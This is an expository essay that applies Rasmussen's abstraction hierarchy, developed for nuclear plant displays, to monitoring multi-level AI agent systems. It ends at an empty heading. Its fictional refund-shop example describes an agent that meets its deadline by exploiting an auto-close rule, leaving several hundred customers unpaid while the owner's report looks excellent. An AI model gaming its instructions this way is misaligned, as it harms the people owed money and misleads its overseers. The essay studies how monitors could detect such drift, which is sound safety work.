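# Means-ends hierarchies for overseeing multi-level AI agent systems

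## The idea and the supervision problem it was made for

A means-ends hierarchy describes one system at several levels, from its purposes at the top to its physical parts at the bottom. Each level is the means of achieving the level above it. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, developed the idea with colleagues at Risø National Laboratory in Roskilde, mainly with nuclear power plants in mind. He called it the abstraction hierarchy, and most of the literature still uses that name. Designers use it to decide what a control room should show, so that operators can diagnose a fault even when nobody has seen it before. People who supervise AI agents that delegate work to other agents have a similar need, but it is far from obvious that the same tool will meet it.

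### Events that nobody planned for

Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, sort the events in a plant by how new they are to its operators and designers. Familiar events happen often enough that operators handle them by practised skill. Other events are rare, but the designers anticipated them and supplied a procedure, an automatic controller or some other aid. When an event occurs that neither group foresaw, operators must improvise a response. Vicente and Rasmussen regard these unanticipated events as the major cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems.

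Careful planning is unlikely to eliminate that last class. Designers of nuclear plants plan for scenarios they judge likely and severe enough to be worth the effort, but these are only a sample of what can happen, as the official task force on the lessons of the Three Mile Island accident pointed out. After that accident, most engineers who wanted better control rooms chose some events and then worked out which readings an operator would need to diagnose each one. Vicente and Rasmussen object that an event missing from the list adds no readings to the display. Operators may still get by, but only if the readings they need happen to be there for some other reason. People who work from an incomplete diagram of possible faults, including technical experts, also tend to forget the faults it leaves out.

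Tidier panels do not solve the problem either. Clear labels and sensible layout reduce slips, where someone means to do the right thing but presses the wrong button. In an unforeseen event, the typical error is a mistake of intention, where the operator misjudges the state of the plant and so chooses the wrong action.

The usual example is Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. According to the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, pressure rose on 28 March 1979 in the circuit that carries cooling water through the reactor. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer, a tank connected to that circuit, opened to bring the pressure down. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. The instruments indicated that it had closed, and coolant poured out as steam without the staff knowing. The control room also had no instrument for the level of coolant in the core, according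 to the NRC's older *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, and this matters even more for display design. Operators judged the coolant level from the level in the pressurizer. Because the pressurizer level was high, they assumed that water covered the core, and several of their actions then made things worse.

Judging the amount of water from the pressurizer level was a reasonable habit. Vicente and Rasmussen explain that it worked as long as the cooling circuit was in its usual state. Once the water reached saturation, meaning it was hot enough to boil at its current pressure, pockets of steam formed and the pressurizer level no longer indicated how much water there was. Nothing on the panel showed when the habit became unsafe. One of the operators, Frederick, later told Congress that the gauges suited the accidents the designers had anticipated, but that beyond those "the indications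 are insufficient" and could lead to wrong inferences. Vicente and Rasmussen would have had the display show directly that the coolant had reached saturation. Saturation is a relation between temperature and pressure, so showing it would have been just as informative if the water had been leaving through a cracked pipe.

The fault behind the Three Mile Island accident had already occurred elsewhere in the industry. On 24 September 1977, eighteen months earlier, an event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio began almost exactly the same way, with a loss of feed water and a relief valve that stayed open. Mike Derivan was the shift supervisor that day, and the editor's note to his *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* describes what happened. The fault was still new to the operators at Three Mile Island and missing from their procedures, which is what matters during an emergency,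 but a well-circulated warning might have helped them as much as a new kind of display. The argument for the hierarchy is stronger for faults that have no such precedent.

### What the accident records showed at Risø

The Risø programme began in the 1960s with a concern for the safety of complex industrial plants, especially nuclear ones. The first studies examined how often instruments and electronics failed. The group then found that it could not estimate a plant's reliability without considering the people who ran it. Technology's Stories' *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations* traces this change from 1961 to 1983, as Rasmussen widened an engineer's notion of reliability to include the operator.

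Accident records pushed the group in the same direction. Vicente and Rasmussen cite reviews of 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air-transport accidents. Their summary, which suits their argument, is that the errors that caused accidents arose when operators met unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated or could not have anticipated.

*Man-machine communication in the light of accident record* (Rasmussen, 1969) took its nuclear cases from the journal *Nuclear Safety* for 1959 to 1965. Fifteen happened at reactors, nine at chemical plants that treated radioactive or fissile material, and five in hot cells, where staff handle radioactive material. Most began during non-routine work such as experiments, maintenance or a first start-up. Human actions set off about three quarters of them, but a simple fumble seemed to matter much in only three cases. Rasmussen judged that in nearly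 all the cases the operators could have chosen and carried out the right action if they had known what state the plant was in.

He turned to aviation because an aeroplane cannot shut itself down as a reactor does after many kinds of error. The hundred or so air accidents looked much the same. Most of the failures came in complex, non-routine situations where the crew had to weigh many readings at once, typically while landing in bad weather.

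So far this agrees with the later summary. But in roughly a third of the nuclear cases someone had departed from a prescribed procedure, and such a procedure exists because somebody foresaw the danger. Rasmussen's explanation was that precautions against rare dangers are a nuisance on ordinary days, so operators "improve" them and use up the safety margin. He wanted to give operators better information before anyone resorted to stricter administrative control. That may have been right, but the dangers had still been foreseen. The 1969 review is good evidence that operators had trouble identifying the state of the plant in unusual conditions, but weaker evidence that nobody could have foreseen those conditions. The fractions are also not very reliable, since one reader sorted 29 complicated stories by his own judgement, and Rasmussen himself warned against drawing statistics from them.

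Rasmussen also noticed that operators tended to distrust a reading when it pointed to a rare and dangerous state, a problem that no display solves by itself. He compared them with the astronomer Lalande, who in 1795 found that a "star" had moved between two nights' observations, blamed an error in his notes, and so failed to discover Neptune.

The Risø group started from the plant in good working order rather than from a list of events. In a working plant, certain relations between variables always hold, so a fault of any kind can be detected because it breaks at least one of them. The hierarchy is a way of finding and arranging those relations. It also drew partly on recordings of technicians and plant operators thinking aloud as they worked. Their reasoning moved between what a machine was for and what it was made of. The hierarchy first appeared in a 1979 Risø technical report, and Rasmussen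 gave the standard account in a 1985 journal paper.

### Five descriptions of one refrigerator

Rasmussen and his colleagues found five levels useful for process control, which deals with plants that heat, pump and transform materials. A kitchen refrigerator is a simple example that shows all five.

| Level | What it describes | In a refrigerator |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Keep food at about 4 °C without using much electricity |
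| Abstract function | Flows and balances of mass, energy, information or value | Heat must leave the cabinet as fast as it leaks in; the heat released into the kitchen equals the heat drawn from the cabinet plus the electrical energy used |
| Generalized function | The basic processes that produce those flows | Evaporating a refrigerant inside, condensing it outside, circulating it, insulating the cabinet |
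| Physical function | The components, what each can do, and how they connect | A compressor with a maximum pressure, two coils, an expansion valve, a door with a rubber seal |
| Physical form | What the components look like and where they are | The compressor at the bottom of the back; the seal, with a small tear near the lower hinge |

A refrigerator's compressor squeezes the refrigerant vapour so that it can condense in the outside coil and give up its heat. Heat has to leave the cabinet as fast as it leaks in so that the food stays cold. Each time the reader asks why, the answer is one level up. Asking how leads back down, from keeping the food cold to getting the heat out, then to the parts that do this and where they are.

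Now suppose the milk is warm. The purpose has failed, and at the level below, either less heat is going out or more is coming in. If the compressor runs constantly and the outside coil is hot, the second is more likely. That points to the insulation, then the door, then the tear in the seal. This diagnosis doesn't require a list of faults that includes "torn seal". The reasoning moved down from the purpose to the damaged part, although the cause acted upwards, from torn seal to warm milk. Surfing Complexity's *Up and down the abstraction hierarchy* (2022) presents this as the general pattern in Rasmussen's model, in which people describe how a system should work from the top down and explain why it has gone wrong from the bottom up.

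All five rows describe the whole refrigerator, each in its own vocabulary. An energy balance uses terms such as "kilowatt-hours" rather than "compressor", and those terms don't help anyone find the door seal. Vicente and Rasmussen borrow this feature from the systems theorists Mesarovic, Macko and Takahara, who called this arrangement a stratified hierarchy. The requirements at one level limit what counts as working properly at the levels below, and events at the lower levels determine what happens at the higher ones.

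Rasmussen added links of purpose to the stratified hierarchy, so that each item is there because it serves something at the level above. Other hierarchies link their levels by size, time scale or authority (as in an office, or among agents that delegate). A parts list links them by containment. A refrigerator's parts list groups the door shelf with the door seal because both belong to the door, but this is little help to someone trying to find out why the milk is warm, since the shelf has nothing to do with heat. Links of purpose let that person rule out every component that does not serve the failing function, and Vicente and Rasmussen consider this the hierarchy's main practical advantage over its rivals.

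The links between levels are rarely one to one. One part can serve several purposes, as the door seal does by keeping out both heat and moisture. Different machinery can also serve the same purpose. Many camping refrigerators, for example, have no compressor and use a gas flame to circulate the refrigerant. A table for one of those would differ in most of its lower rows but hardly at all at the top. Five levels suited process plants, but Vicente and Rasmussen expect both the number of levels and their content to vary with the kind of system.

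### Skill, rules, knowledge and what a display should do about them

The hierarchy determines what information a display should contain. To decide what form that information should take, Rasmussen distinguished three ways in which people control what they do. Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly without conscious attention, like riding a bicycle. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a cue and applies a stored rule or a written procedure. In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits, so the person has to reason towards an explicit goal from an understanding of how the system works. An operator can use a single flow meter in all three ways: keeping its needle on a mark, treating a certain reading as the cue to recalibrate, or, if recalibration changes nothing, considering whether there is a leak. Knowledge-based reasoning is slow and laborious and sometimes goes badly wrong, so people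 avoid it when they can, even when they shouldn't. Faust, another of the operators at Three Mile Island, recalled trying to determine which procedure to follow, although nobody had written one for what was happening.

An ecological interface is a display designed with both ideas in mind. It shows the constraints at every level of the hierarchy. A constraint is a relation that holds while the system works as intended, such as the refrigerator's energy balance. A conventional mimic display shows the pipes and components with their readings, so the operator has to work out the balances mentally. Vicente and Rasmussen recommend that operators be able to act directly on the objects on the screen, which suits skilled movement. They also recommend that each visual cue correspond consistently to one constraint in the plant, so that an operator who merely reacts to cues will usually react correctly.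 Finally, the display should show the whole hierarchy, so that operators can use it as a model to reason with when familiar cues don't cover the situation. The word "ecological" comes from a school of psychology that studies perception together with its surroundings.

The operator still has to detect and diagnose problems under this scheme. The display supplies the information needed to do so, but Vicente and Rasmussen note that an operator may still overlook or misread it, as Lalande did with his star. An early experiment on a simulated plant favoured the approach, mainly among people who already knew the theory.

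### Agents that hand work to other agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a step towards a goal, takes it, looks at the result and chooses again. Most steps are calls to tools, which are other programs that search a database, run code, send a message or make a payment. In a multi-level agent system, a person gives a task to one agent, the orchestrator, which splits it up and hands the parts to other agents. Those agents call tools and may delegate some of their work to further agents. They pass their results back up, and the orchestrator combines them. An agent two levels down may see only its own instructions and a few files, not the person's original request.

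Suppose an online shop has a backlog of four thousand refund requests. The owner wants everyone who is owed money to receive it and everyone else to get a clear answer. The orchestrator assigns one agent to sort the requests, another to check them against past orders and a third to make the payments. It tells a fourth to close all open requests by Friday. The fourth agent discovers that the shop's software automatically closes any request when the customer hasn't replied to a question for two days. So it sends a question to every customer whose case looks difficult, and waits. By Friday, no requests are open. The agent has followed its instruction and the owner's summary looks excellent, but several hundred people are still owed money.

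Drift from purpose is a state in which the agents' actions no longer serve the purposes of the system, whether or not each agent is following its local instruction. The definition applies regardless of motive, so it covers an agent that closes requests too cleverly, one that misreads a currency and pays out a tenth of what the shop owes, and one that is deliberately working towards something else. The purpose can also be lost gradually in a long chain of delegation, as each agent restates the task to the next in slightly different words.

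A monitor is a person, program or model that watches such a system and can raise an alarm or stop it. Checking each action against the instruction behind it would not catch the refund case, because the action and the instruction agree. A list of known bad behaviours, such as deleting records or sending out passwords, would catch it only if somebody had thought to include this particular trick. A control room designed from a list of events has the same weakness. The count of open requests is like the pressurizer level at Three Mile Island. It is a good guide to whether customers are getting their answers while work goes on as usual, but nobody can tell from the count alone when that stops being true. A monitor that could look one level up and compare the money owed with the money paid would see the problem at once.

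The idea may not transfer well to agent systems. Physical laws guarantee a refrigerator's energy balance, but a refund reaches the right customer only if people and programs make sure it does. An orchestrator may also decide how to divide the work while it is running, so no designer can describe the lower levels in advance. Vicente and Rasmussen's method requires that someone be able to state a system's constraints before anyone can display them. They saw no objection in principle to using it outside process control, and cited a library search system that its users liked, but they considered the question open until someone had tested it properly. For agent systems, the narrower question is whether a means-ends description would help a monitor notice drift from purpose that it would otherwise miss.

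## Building a means-ends hierarchy

A means-ends table is easy to fill in for a refrigerator because everyone knows what a refrigerator is for. For a power station or a team of software agents, someone has to find out what belongs at each level, a job engineers call work domain analysis. The work domain is the system being controlled, described independently of whoever controls it and of any particular task.

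In *Work Domain Analysis*, Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan (2005) set out a method for Australia's defence research organisation. They had found that work domain analysis was used mostly by people who had helped develop it or could learn it directly from an expert. Their running example is an ordinary home.

An analyst who watches a family for a week and writes down what they do will record that they come in through the front door. This is a task analysis, and it may describe the week well, but it will probably miss the window that somebody climbs through after forgetting the keys. An analyst who records the walls, doors and windows instead covers both ways in, as well as the back door. Naikar and colleagues call this second kind of description event-independent, because it stays true whatever happens that week. A monitor looking for faults that nobody foresaw also needs an event-independent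 description. A log of how refund agents usually handle a claim is not enough, because it leaves out the unusual ways they could handle one.

### The order of work

The analyst first sets the boundary of the system, which depends on the purpose of the analysis. An analysis of a house as shelter covers the roof, pipes and boiler, whose behavior is mostly determined by physics, while an analysis of the family's wellbeing covers budgets, habits and agreements. Physical domains like the first are law-driven and social domains like the second are intent-driven, although most real systems are a mixture. It helps to decide early which kind of constraint dominates, because people can break a household budget but not the conservation of energy.

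The purposes come next. Naikar and colleagues divide them into the reason the system exists, the other things its people value, and outside demands on it, such as laws. These often conflict. For example, a family may want a second storey for a growing household, but planning rules may forbid it. The model should include both the family's aim and the rules, because a system can look successful on one purpose while failing on another, and an overseer who sees only the first would miss the failure. A purpose also has to hold across situations, so shelter counts as a purpose, but entertaining friends tonight is only a goal.

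The analyst then looks for quantities that flow through the system or stay constant in total. In a process plant, these are mass and energy. In a household, they are money and time, and the second level usually also needs a criterion, such as income exceeding spending by a certain amount each week. Rasmussen later suggested renaming this level "values and priority measures" so that it would suit offices and hospitals as well as process plants. Naikar and colleagues generally prefer a stated criterion to an entry such as "flow of money", because people can use a criterion to judge how well things are going.

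After the flows, the analyst lists the functions, which are the jobs that have to get done, such as cooking, cleaning and accounting, described without mentioning any equipment. Below them, the analyst lists the equipment, with what each item can do and its limits. An item's name is often not enough to show this. Naikar and colleagues give the example of two aircraft sensors that both detect other objects. A radar finds their range and bearing, while an electronic support system finds their bearing and identity, so one can't fully replace the other. The list should also include abilities that nobody normally uses. For example, a dishwasher's water supply is there for washing and rinsing, but a person improvising in an emergency could drink from it. In a system run by AI agents, unexpected shortcuts are also likely to come from a tool's unused abilities.

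The lowest level records what the equipment looks like and where it is. After filling in all the levels, the analyst draws a line from each entry to whatever it serves on the level above, then tests the lines by asking "why" and "how" of every entry, as with the refrigerator. If a piece of equipment has no answer to "why", it may be surplus, or the analyst may have forgotten a purpose. If a purpose has no answer to "how", the system has no means of achieving it.

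Building a means-ends hierarchy takes more than one pass. The method that Naikar and colleagues propose has nine steps, three of which produce successive drafts of the model. For the second draft, the analyst watches people at work, walks through scenarios with them and interviews them. The last step is validation.

### Levels and parts

Each level can describe the system coarsely or finely, so analysts usually draw the model as a grid. The levels run down the side, and a part-whole decomposition runs across the top, from the whole system through its subsystems to single components. In the home, the function row starts with meals, rest and housework for the whole house, then lists storing, preparing and cooking food for the kitchen, and washing, rinsing and drying for the dishwasher. Moving right along the row still describes functions, but for a smaller part of the house, while moving down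 changes the kind of thing described, such as from washing to water pipes and detergent.

People confuse the two directions because they tend to move in both at once. Rasmussen's studies of technicians found that they thought about purposes when considering the whole system and about physical details when looking at one component. Their reasoning ran roughly along the diagonal of the grid, from top left to bottom right. An analyst can therefore leave many cells empty, and choosing which ones to fill is part of the method.

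The distinction matters for agents because delegation also looks like a hierarchy. If an orchestrator gives refund claims above €100 to one agent and the rest to another, it has divided the work into parts. Neither part is a means to the other, and the split doesn't explain what refunds are for.

### Two reservoirs

The best-known worked example is DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation), a simulated plant built for experiments on operators. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990) describe it level by level in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*. The plant has two water streams, each with a pump and three valves, and two reservoirs, each with a heater. Either stream can feed either reservoir. The operator has to keep one reservoir at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C, with enough water in both to meet a demand set outside the plant. Every control acts with a delay. Overflowing damages a reservoir,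 as does heating it while empty.

At the level of functional purpose, the plant exists to supply water at the right temperature and in the right quantity. Vicente and Rasmussen add that the operator must do this within limits, such as not boiling the water.

The abstract function level describes the system in terms of mass and energy rather than components such as pumps. Each reservoir has a source, a store and an outflow for mass. It also has a store and an outflow for energy, but energy has two sources, the heater and the incoming water. The volume of water in a reservoir changes at the rate (mass inflow rate − mass outflow rate) / density.

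The generalized function level describes the ordinary processes behind those flows: supplying water, heating it, storing it and letting it out. Mass and energy are linked at this level because incoming water cools the reservoir, stored water holds the heat, and outgoing water carries energy away.

Physical function covers the six valves, two pumps and two heaters, with their settings. A valve's setting belongs here, but the flow through the valve belongs one level up. Comparing the two can reveal a fault. If a valve is open and nothing is flowing through it, something has blocked it. At Three Mile Island, a valve looked closed on the panel while there was still flow through it. Physical form, the bottom level, describes the appearance and position of the same components.

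The links between the levels then show where one action will have side effects. Temperature depends on how much energy each unit of water holds: T = E / (ρcV), where E is the stored energy, ρ is the density of water, c is its specific heat capacity (the energy needed to warm a kilogram by one degree), and V is its volume. The temperature purpose therefore connects to both the mass balance and the energy balance, while the quantity purpose connects only to the mass balance. If a reservoir holds 100 litres at 40 °C and the operator adds 10 litres at 10 °C to prepare for higher demand, the temperature drops to about 37 °C even though the heater setting hasn't changed. No redesign can prevent this as long as the plant has to control both temperature and volume.

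Other side effects come from the designers' choices. Each stream of water brings in both mass and energy, which separate equipment could have handled. The two reservoirs also share the streams, so opening a valve for one can reduce the supply to the other. Giving each reservoir its own stream would prevent this, but it would also remove the backup, so a blocked pump would leave one reservoir with no supply.

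An ordinary drawing of the pipes shows that the reservoirs share their supply. It doesn't show that adding water changes the temperature, because it leaves out mass and energy. The missing levels contain that information, but this example doesn't show whether people do better when they can see those levels. The experiments on DURESS test that.

DURESS is also an unusually easy case because, unlike a refund department, it has equations written by its builders, and the analyst can read most of the constraints from them.

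### A refund operation run by agents

This section expands the previous section's fictional example of an online shop. The shop has €250,000 to cover its 4,000 open refund claims and the cost of handling them, and the same team of AI agents does the work.

The boundary encloses the claims, the money, the customer records, the access permissions and the software tools that act on them. Customers and banks are outside it. The agents are also outside for now, just as the operator is outside DURESS, although their place is harder to settle than a human operator's. The operation's purposes are to pay valid claims, refuse invalid ones, protect customer data and stay in budget. These purposes can conflict. For example, refusing valid claims would help the operation stay in budget, and reading far more about customers than their claims require would help it spot false claims.

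| Level | The whole operation | Payments only |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Pay valid claims; refuse invalid ones; protect customer data; stay in budget | Each approved customer gets the right sum, once |
| Abstract function | Claims, money, data and permissions: where they enter, where they stay, where they leave | Money approved, money sent, money that banks return, money left in the budget |
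| Generalized function | Receiving claims, establishing the facts, deciding, paying, explaining the decision, granting and withdrawing access | Matching a payment to a decision, sending it, confirming that it arrived |
| Physical function | Claims software, order database, payment service, email tool and access keys, with the limits of each | A payment service that takes up to €500 at a time and does not reject duplicates |
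| Physical form | The servers, accounts and files where all of this sits | The service's address, the account it draws on, the log where it records payments |

A claim that enters the operation should be paid, refused, withdrawn by the customer or still open. But the claims software also closes cases after two days without a reply. When the analyst lists that feature in the fourth row and asks why it is there, the answer is presumably to clear abandoned enquiries. For a customer with a valid claim, no line connects the feature to any of the four purposes above it. The hierarchy therefore shows the trick that emptied the shop's queue by Friday as a way for claims to leave the system without a decision. Nobody had to think of the trick beforehand, but somebody did have to read the software's manual closely enough to list the feature. This example can't show how often analysts would do that,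 because its author already knew about the loophole.

The four flows also differ more than the table suggests. Money follows the rules of bookkeeping, so a missing euro must have gone somewhere. Claims behave similarly as long as nobody can delete one without leaving a record. Data is different because copying a customer's address leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing after a leak. The second-level entry for data therefore has to be a rule, for example that an agent may open a customer's record only for a claim that needs it. Permissions have the same problem, since an agent that passes its access key to another agent still has the key.

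The shop has side effects like those in DURESS. If it asks for a photograph of every damaged item, it will refuse more false claims, but also some true ones from people who have thrown the item away. No redesign will remove that conflict while the evidence is imperfect. If all the agents share one key to the order database, the shop can't withdraw access from a misbehaving agent without stopping every other check. This problem comes only from a shortcut in the setup, and giving each agent its own key would fix it. Someone who asks how the shop protects customer data will find this shared key, which is fairly weak protection.

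A more serious difference from DURESS, which can't gain a third pump while it runs, is that an agent that can write and run code can create a new tool during a task, and the fourth row will then be out of date. Vicente and Rasmussen concede that a fault may make some property important that the designer never put on the display. They still expect the hierarchy to support operators in abnormal conditions, because the plant's original design limits the means available for dealing with a fault, and the laws of nature always hold. The original design limits this kind of agent less tightly. The analyst can partly get around this by listing the ability to run code as a piece of equipment, along with the limits of the environment where the code runs. That gives an outer limit on what new tools could do, but it is much less specific than a list of six valves.

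### Mistakes, and how to spot them

The most common mistake when starting from an agent system's instructions is to enter tasks as functions. "Close all open requests by Friday" is a task, because it has a deadline and would disappear if the orchestrator divided the work differently. The function behind it is deciding claims, which the shop would need to do with different agents or none. Naikar and colleagues make a related point, that a model should contain the category "cooking" rather than instances such as boiling pasta or baking a cake. A model made up of instances quickly gets long and still omits any that come up later.

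Links can go wrong by recording what happens next instead of what something is for. Naikar and colleagues give the example of someone who puts water in a pot, puts the pot on the stove, lights the stove, boils the water and adds the pasta. Asking "why" exposes the mistake, since the pot of water isn't there to light the stove. The mistake is harder to spot in refund work. Sorting comes before checking, and checking comes before paying, so "we sort the claims so that we can check them" sounds like a reason. It helps to ask whether the supposed purpose could be achieved without the supposed means. The shop could check claims in the order they arrived, so sorting is a convenience and the link only shows the sequence.

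Vicente made the same distinction between things and actions. A furnace and a fireplace are means of keeping warm, so they belong in the hierarchy. Going down to the basement and lighting a fire are steps that somebody takes, and belong in a description of tasks. It is easy to put such steps in the hierarchy by mistake, probably because the everyday meaning of "means" covers both things and actions.

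Novices also tend to make a new level by adding detail to the old one. For example, they put "boiling pasta" below "cooking", although both terms describe preparing food. Putting "paying by card" below "paying" is the same error. When the level changes, the vocabulary changes too, as when "paying a customer" is on one row and "a payment service with a €500 limit" is on the row below.

### Writing down the reasons for software

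Nancy Leveson, who works on software safety at MIT, applied Rasmussen's hierarchy to specifications, the documents from which engineers build programs. A specification usually states what the program must do but not why, so an engineer who later changes the program has to guess the reasons. In *Intent specifications* (2000), Leveson proposed a format that supports the way people solve problems. It keeps the system's purpose, design principles, required behaviour and code on separate levels. Links between the levels record why each decision was made, so a reader can trace a line of code back to the need behind it. In her retrospective, *Rasmussen's legacy* (2017), Leveson names the abstraction hierarchy as the basis of the format.

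In the refund shop, an intent specification for the claims software would record the two-day closing rule and its purpose, which was to stop abandoned enquiries from cluttering the queue. A reviewer who later found several hundred closures in one week, all following a question from the same agent, could then see that they had nothing to do with that purpose. Without the record, the software would appear to be working as designed.

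Real projects have used the format. In *Reducing the Effects of Requirements Changes through System Design*, Navarro, Leveson and Lundqvist worked with an intent specification for the control software of a NASA robot meant to service the heat-resistant tiles on the Space Shuttle. They wanted to limit how far a change in one requirement spreads through a design, and used the robot to show that their approach was practical on real software. This is good evidence that engineers can write intent specifications for a serious machine, but it doesn't show how much trouble they save.

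Timing makes a means-ends hierarchy difficult to build for agents. Leveson's engineers decide how the software will work and then write down why, before anyone runs it. An orchestrator that divides the work as it goes would have to record its reasons while assigning the work. The shop could write a specification in advance for its database and payment service, which change slowly. For the division of labour, it could at best require the orchestrator to state which purpose each assignment serves, and somebody would then have to check whether the statement was true.

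### Are the levels real?

Morten Lind, a Danish control engineer, criticized the hierarchy's use in power plants, the domain it was developed for, in *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* (2003). He argued that the meaning of the levels, and of the relations between them, was too vague. He also wanted analysts to stop committing to a fixed number of levels and pay more attention to how they identify the levels of a given system.

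A pump in a nuclear power plant shows how the vagueness causes trouble. Naikar and colleagues cite Reising's observation that such a pump circulates fluid during normal production but can heat it during start-up. An analyst could reasonably file heating under physical function, because the pump can do it, or under generalized function, because it is one of the basic processes the plant needs during start-up. An analyst who just writes "pump" leaves heating out of the model.

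Published models disagree in this way. Naikar and colleagues found "safety" among the purposes in some models and on the second level in others. Some analysts kept equipment out of the third level, as the definition requires, but others didn't. Most used five levels, but a few used three or four. Naikar and colleagues could not tell whether these differences reflect real differences between the systems or just a lack of clear definitions. They advise putting an item at whichever level workers in that domain think about it, or whichever level suits the purpose of the analysis. This is sensible advice for an analyst working alone, but it doesn't help resolve disagreements between analysts.

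Vicente and Rasmussen had already partly answered Lind in 1992, when they presented the hierarchy as a framework whose levels vary with the domain. Rasmussen seems to have changed his mind afterwards. According to Naikar and colleagues, he had once suspected that the five levels might only reflect work with heat and steam, but became convinced that they were necessary and sufficient in general. Vicente still saw no reason to expect the same five levels in every domain.

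If the 1992 position is right, Lind is right about the fixed number of levels. The complaint about vagueness also stands, because saying that levels vary doesn't tell anyone how to recognise one. Naikar and colleagues sketch a procedure for that, which they present as the beginning of a method. The analyst collects the things people mention while they work, asks how and why about each, groups the answers into categories, and arranges the categories by which serves which. For a team of agents, it isn't clear whose thinking the analyst should study, but the overseer's is the natural choice because the overseer has to use the result.

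The concession also weakens Vicente and Rasmussen's 1990 argument that experiments should determine only the form of a display, because analysis alone can establish its content. That is believable for DURESS, where anyone who doubts an entry can check the equations. But where the levels depend on the analyst's judgement, so does the content, and the analyst can be wrong. One analyst of the refund shop might treat permissions as a flow, and another might not think of it. The second analyst's hierarchy would look just as tidy, but checks derived from it would not detect an agent sharing its key.

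Lind also warns that clarifying the levels with stricter definitions will inevitably narrow the range of domains they fit. Lind's own multilevel flow modelling takes this stricter approach, describing a plant with a small set of exactly defined functions. In the refund shop, a strict vocabulary of sources, stores and outflows would suit the money well and the claims fairly well. It would suit customer data badly, because a thief can copy the data without reducing what is in the store.

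## Where controllers and AI agents fit in the hierarchy

In a team of AI agents, the orchestrator's log records which agent gave which job to which other agent. These records form a delegation hierarchy, with the owner's request at the top and tool calls at the bottom. A designer is likely to use it as the means-ends hierarchy, which is probably the easiest mistake to make when drawing one. As Vicente and Rasmussen point out, links of authority or information flow have no explicit relation to goals. Lintern and Kugler describe the same arrangement of authority and information flow in organisations, where management decisions travel down through the levels and information about the work travels back up.

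In the refund team, the checking agent has one superior and one instruction in the delegation tree, but its work affects all four of the shop's purposes in the means-ends hierarchy. Comparing claims with past orders lets valid claims through, stops invalid ones and keeps spending down. It also affects customer data, because the agent has to open people's order histories. A monitor that followed the delegation tree would judge the agent by whether it checked the claims, and would have no reason to track how many histories it read.

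Protecting customer data is a purpose that depends on agents in several branches. Suppose the checking agent pastes a customer's order history into its notes, and the payment agent, in another branch, copies those notes into the payment reference. The order history then appears on a bank statement, even though both agents did their jobs. The orchestrator is the only agent above both of them, and it never gave an instruction about data because protecting data is not a task that can be completed. The means-ends hierarchy puts both steps under the same entry, which covers where customer data leaves the operation.

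Authority is easy to confuse with abstraction, partly because the two tend to go together in human organisations. Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues interviewed people in two energy-distribution companies for *Levels of abstraction in human supervisory control teams* (2006). Managers worked mainly at the levels of functional purpose and abstract function, and operational staff worked mainly at physical function and physical form. Stanton, Salmon and Walker report a similar split by role in one energy company in *The role of the abstraction hierarchy in team performance*, although the two papers may draw on some of the same interviews.

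These results describe which levels people attend to, not where the people themselves belong in the hierarchy. A manager may think mostly about purposes, but serving the manager isn't the purpose of maintaining a transformer. Interviews also can't show whether a team performs better or worse when its members divide the levels this way. Neither group worked mainly at generalized function, the middle level. Stanton and colleagues regard managers, operational staff and technology as parts of one larger problem-solving system, and people in such a system can fill a gap like this by talking to each other. Worker agents can't do this as easily, so a monitor for an agent team may have to cover levels that none of the agents attends to.

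### Controllers inside the plant

If the delegation tree is not the means-ends hierarchy, we still have to decide where the agents belong. The analysis of DURESS left the operator outside the work domain, which is reasonable for a person sitting at a panel. But most plants also contain automatic controllers, which are harder to place. A refrigerator's thermostat, for example, switches the compressor on when the cabinet gets warm. It is a component with wiring and a temperature range, so it belongs with the equipment. But its purpose is to keep the food at about 4 °C, which is almost word for word the purpose at the top of the table. Engineers call this the problem of embedded control.

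Leaving controllers out of the hierarchy can hide a fault. On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed on its approach to Amsterdam after its left radio altimeter failed and its autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, went into the wrong mode. Amelink (2010), in *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis*, quotes the Dutch Safety Board's finding that only one indication in the cockpit referred to this mode. The crew also had no information about how the altimeter's failure affected the autothrottle. An accurate description of the aircraft's speed, height and lift could still have omitted that connection.

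Lind's *Means and ends of control* (2004) argues that embedded controls are a problem for every kind of means-end analysis, because means-end analysis has no proper definition of control. Other researchers had modified the abstraction hierarchy to get around the problem. Lind defines control as a relation between two subsystems that gives one the role of controller and the other the role of the thing it controls. You therefore can't tell that a subsystem is a controller by examining it alone, just as you can't tell that a person is a tenant without knowing about their relation to a landlord.

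This definition produces two hierarchies for the same plant. The process hierarchy describes what happens to the water, heat or money, and the control hierarchy describes what regulates what. Lind calls them distinct but entangled. *Control functions in MFM* (Lind, 2011), a later paper on Lind's multilevel flow modelling (MFM), includes a water tank example that shows the entanglement. A pump fills the tank, an outlet drains it, and a controller adjusts the pump to keep the water at a set level. The pump appears in both hierarchies. In the process hierarchy it moves water, and in the control hierarchy it is the means by which the controller acts.

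Lind also distinguishes the plant's objective, which is to keep the water at the set level, from the controller's objective, which concerns how well it controls, for example how quickly it corrects a deviation. Likewise, an agent that answers every claim within a minute may perform very well as a controller even though the shop is paying the wrong people.

A monitor also has a practical reason to look at both hierarchies. A good controller can hide a fault. If the tank leaks, the controller runs the pump harder and keeps the level where it should be. The controller is doing its job, so someone who watches only the level will see nothing wrong. Comparing the water the pump delivers with the water that leaves through the outlet reveals the leak. In the refund shop, a capable checking agent could similarly hide the sorting agent's errors by correcting them for weeks, until there were too many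 to correct.

One controller can also set another's target. Lind's second example is a loop of water that carries heat from one heat exchanger to another. A flow controller adjusts the pump to keep the water moving at a certain rate. A temperature controller sets that rate, and raises it when the hot exchanger gets too hot. This is a very simple form of delegation, and it can fail as other delegation does. If the temperature controller sets the rate too low, the flow controller can meet its target exactly while the exchanger overheats, just as the refund agent met its target exactly by emptying the queue by Friday.

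### What a log of changes leaves out

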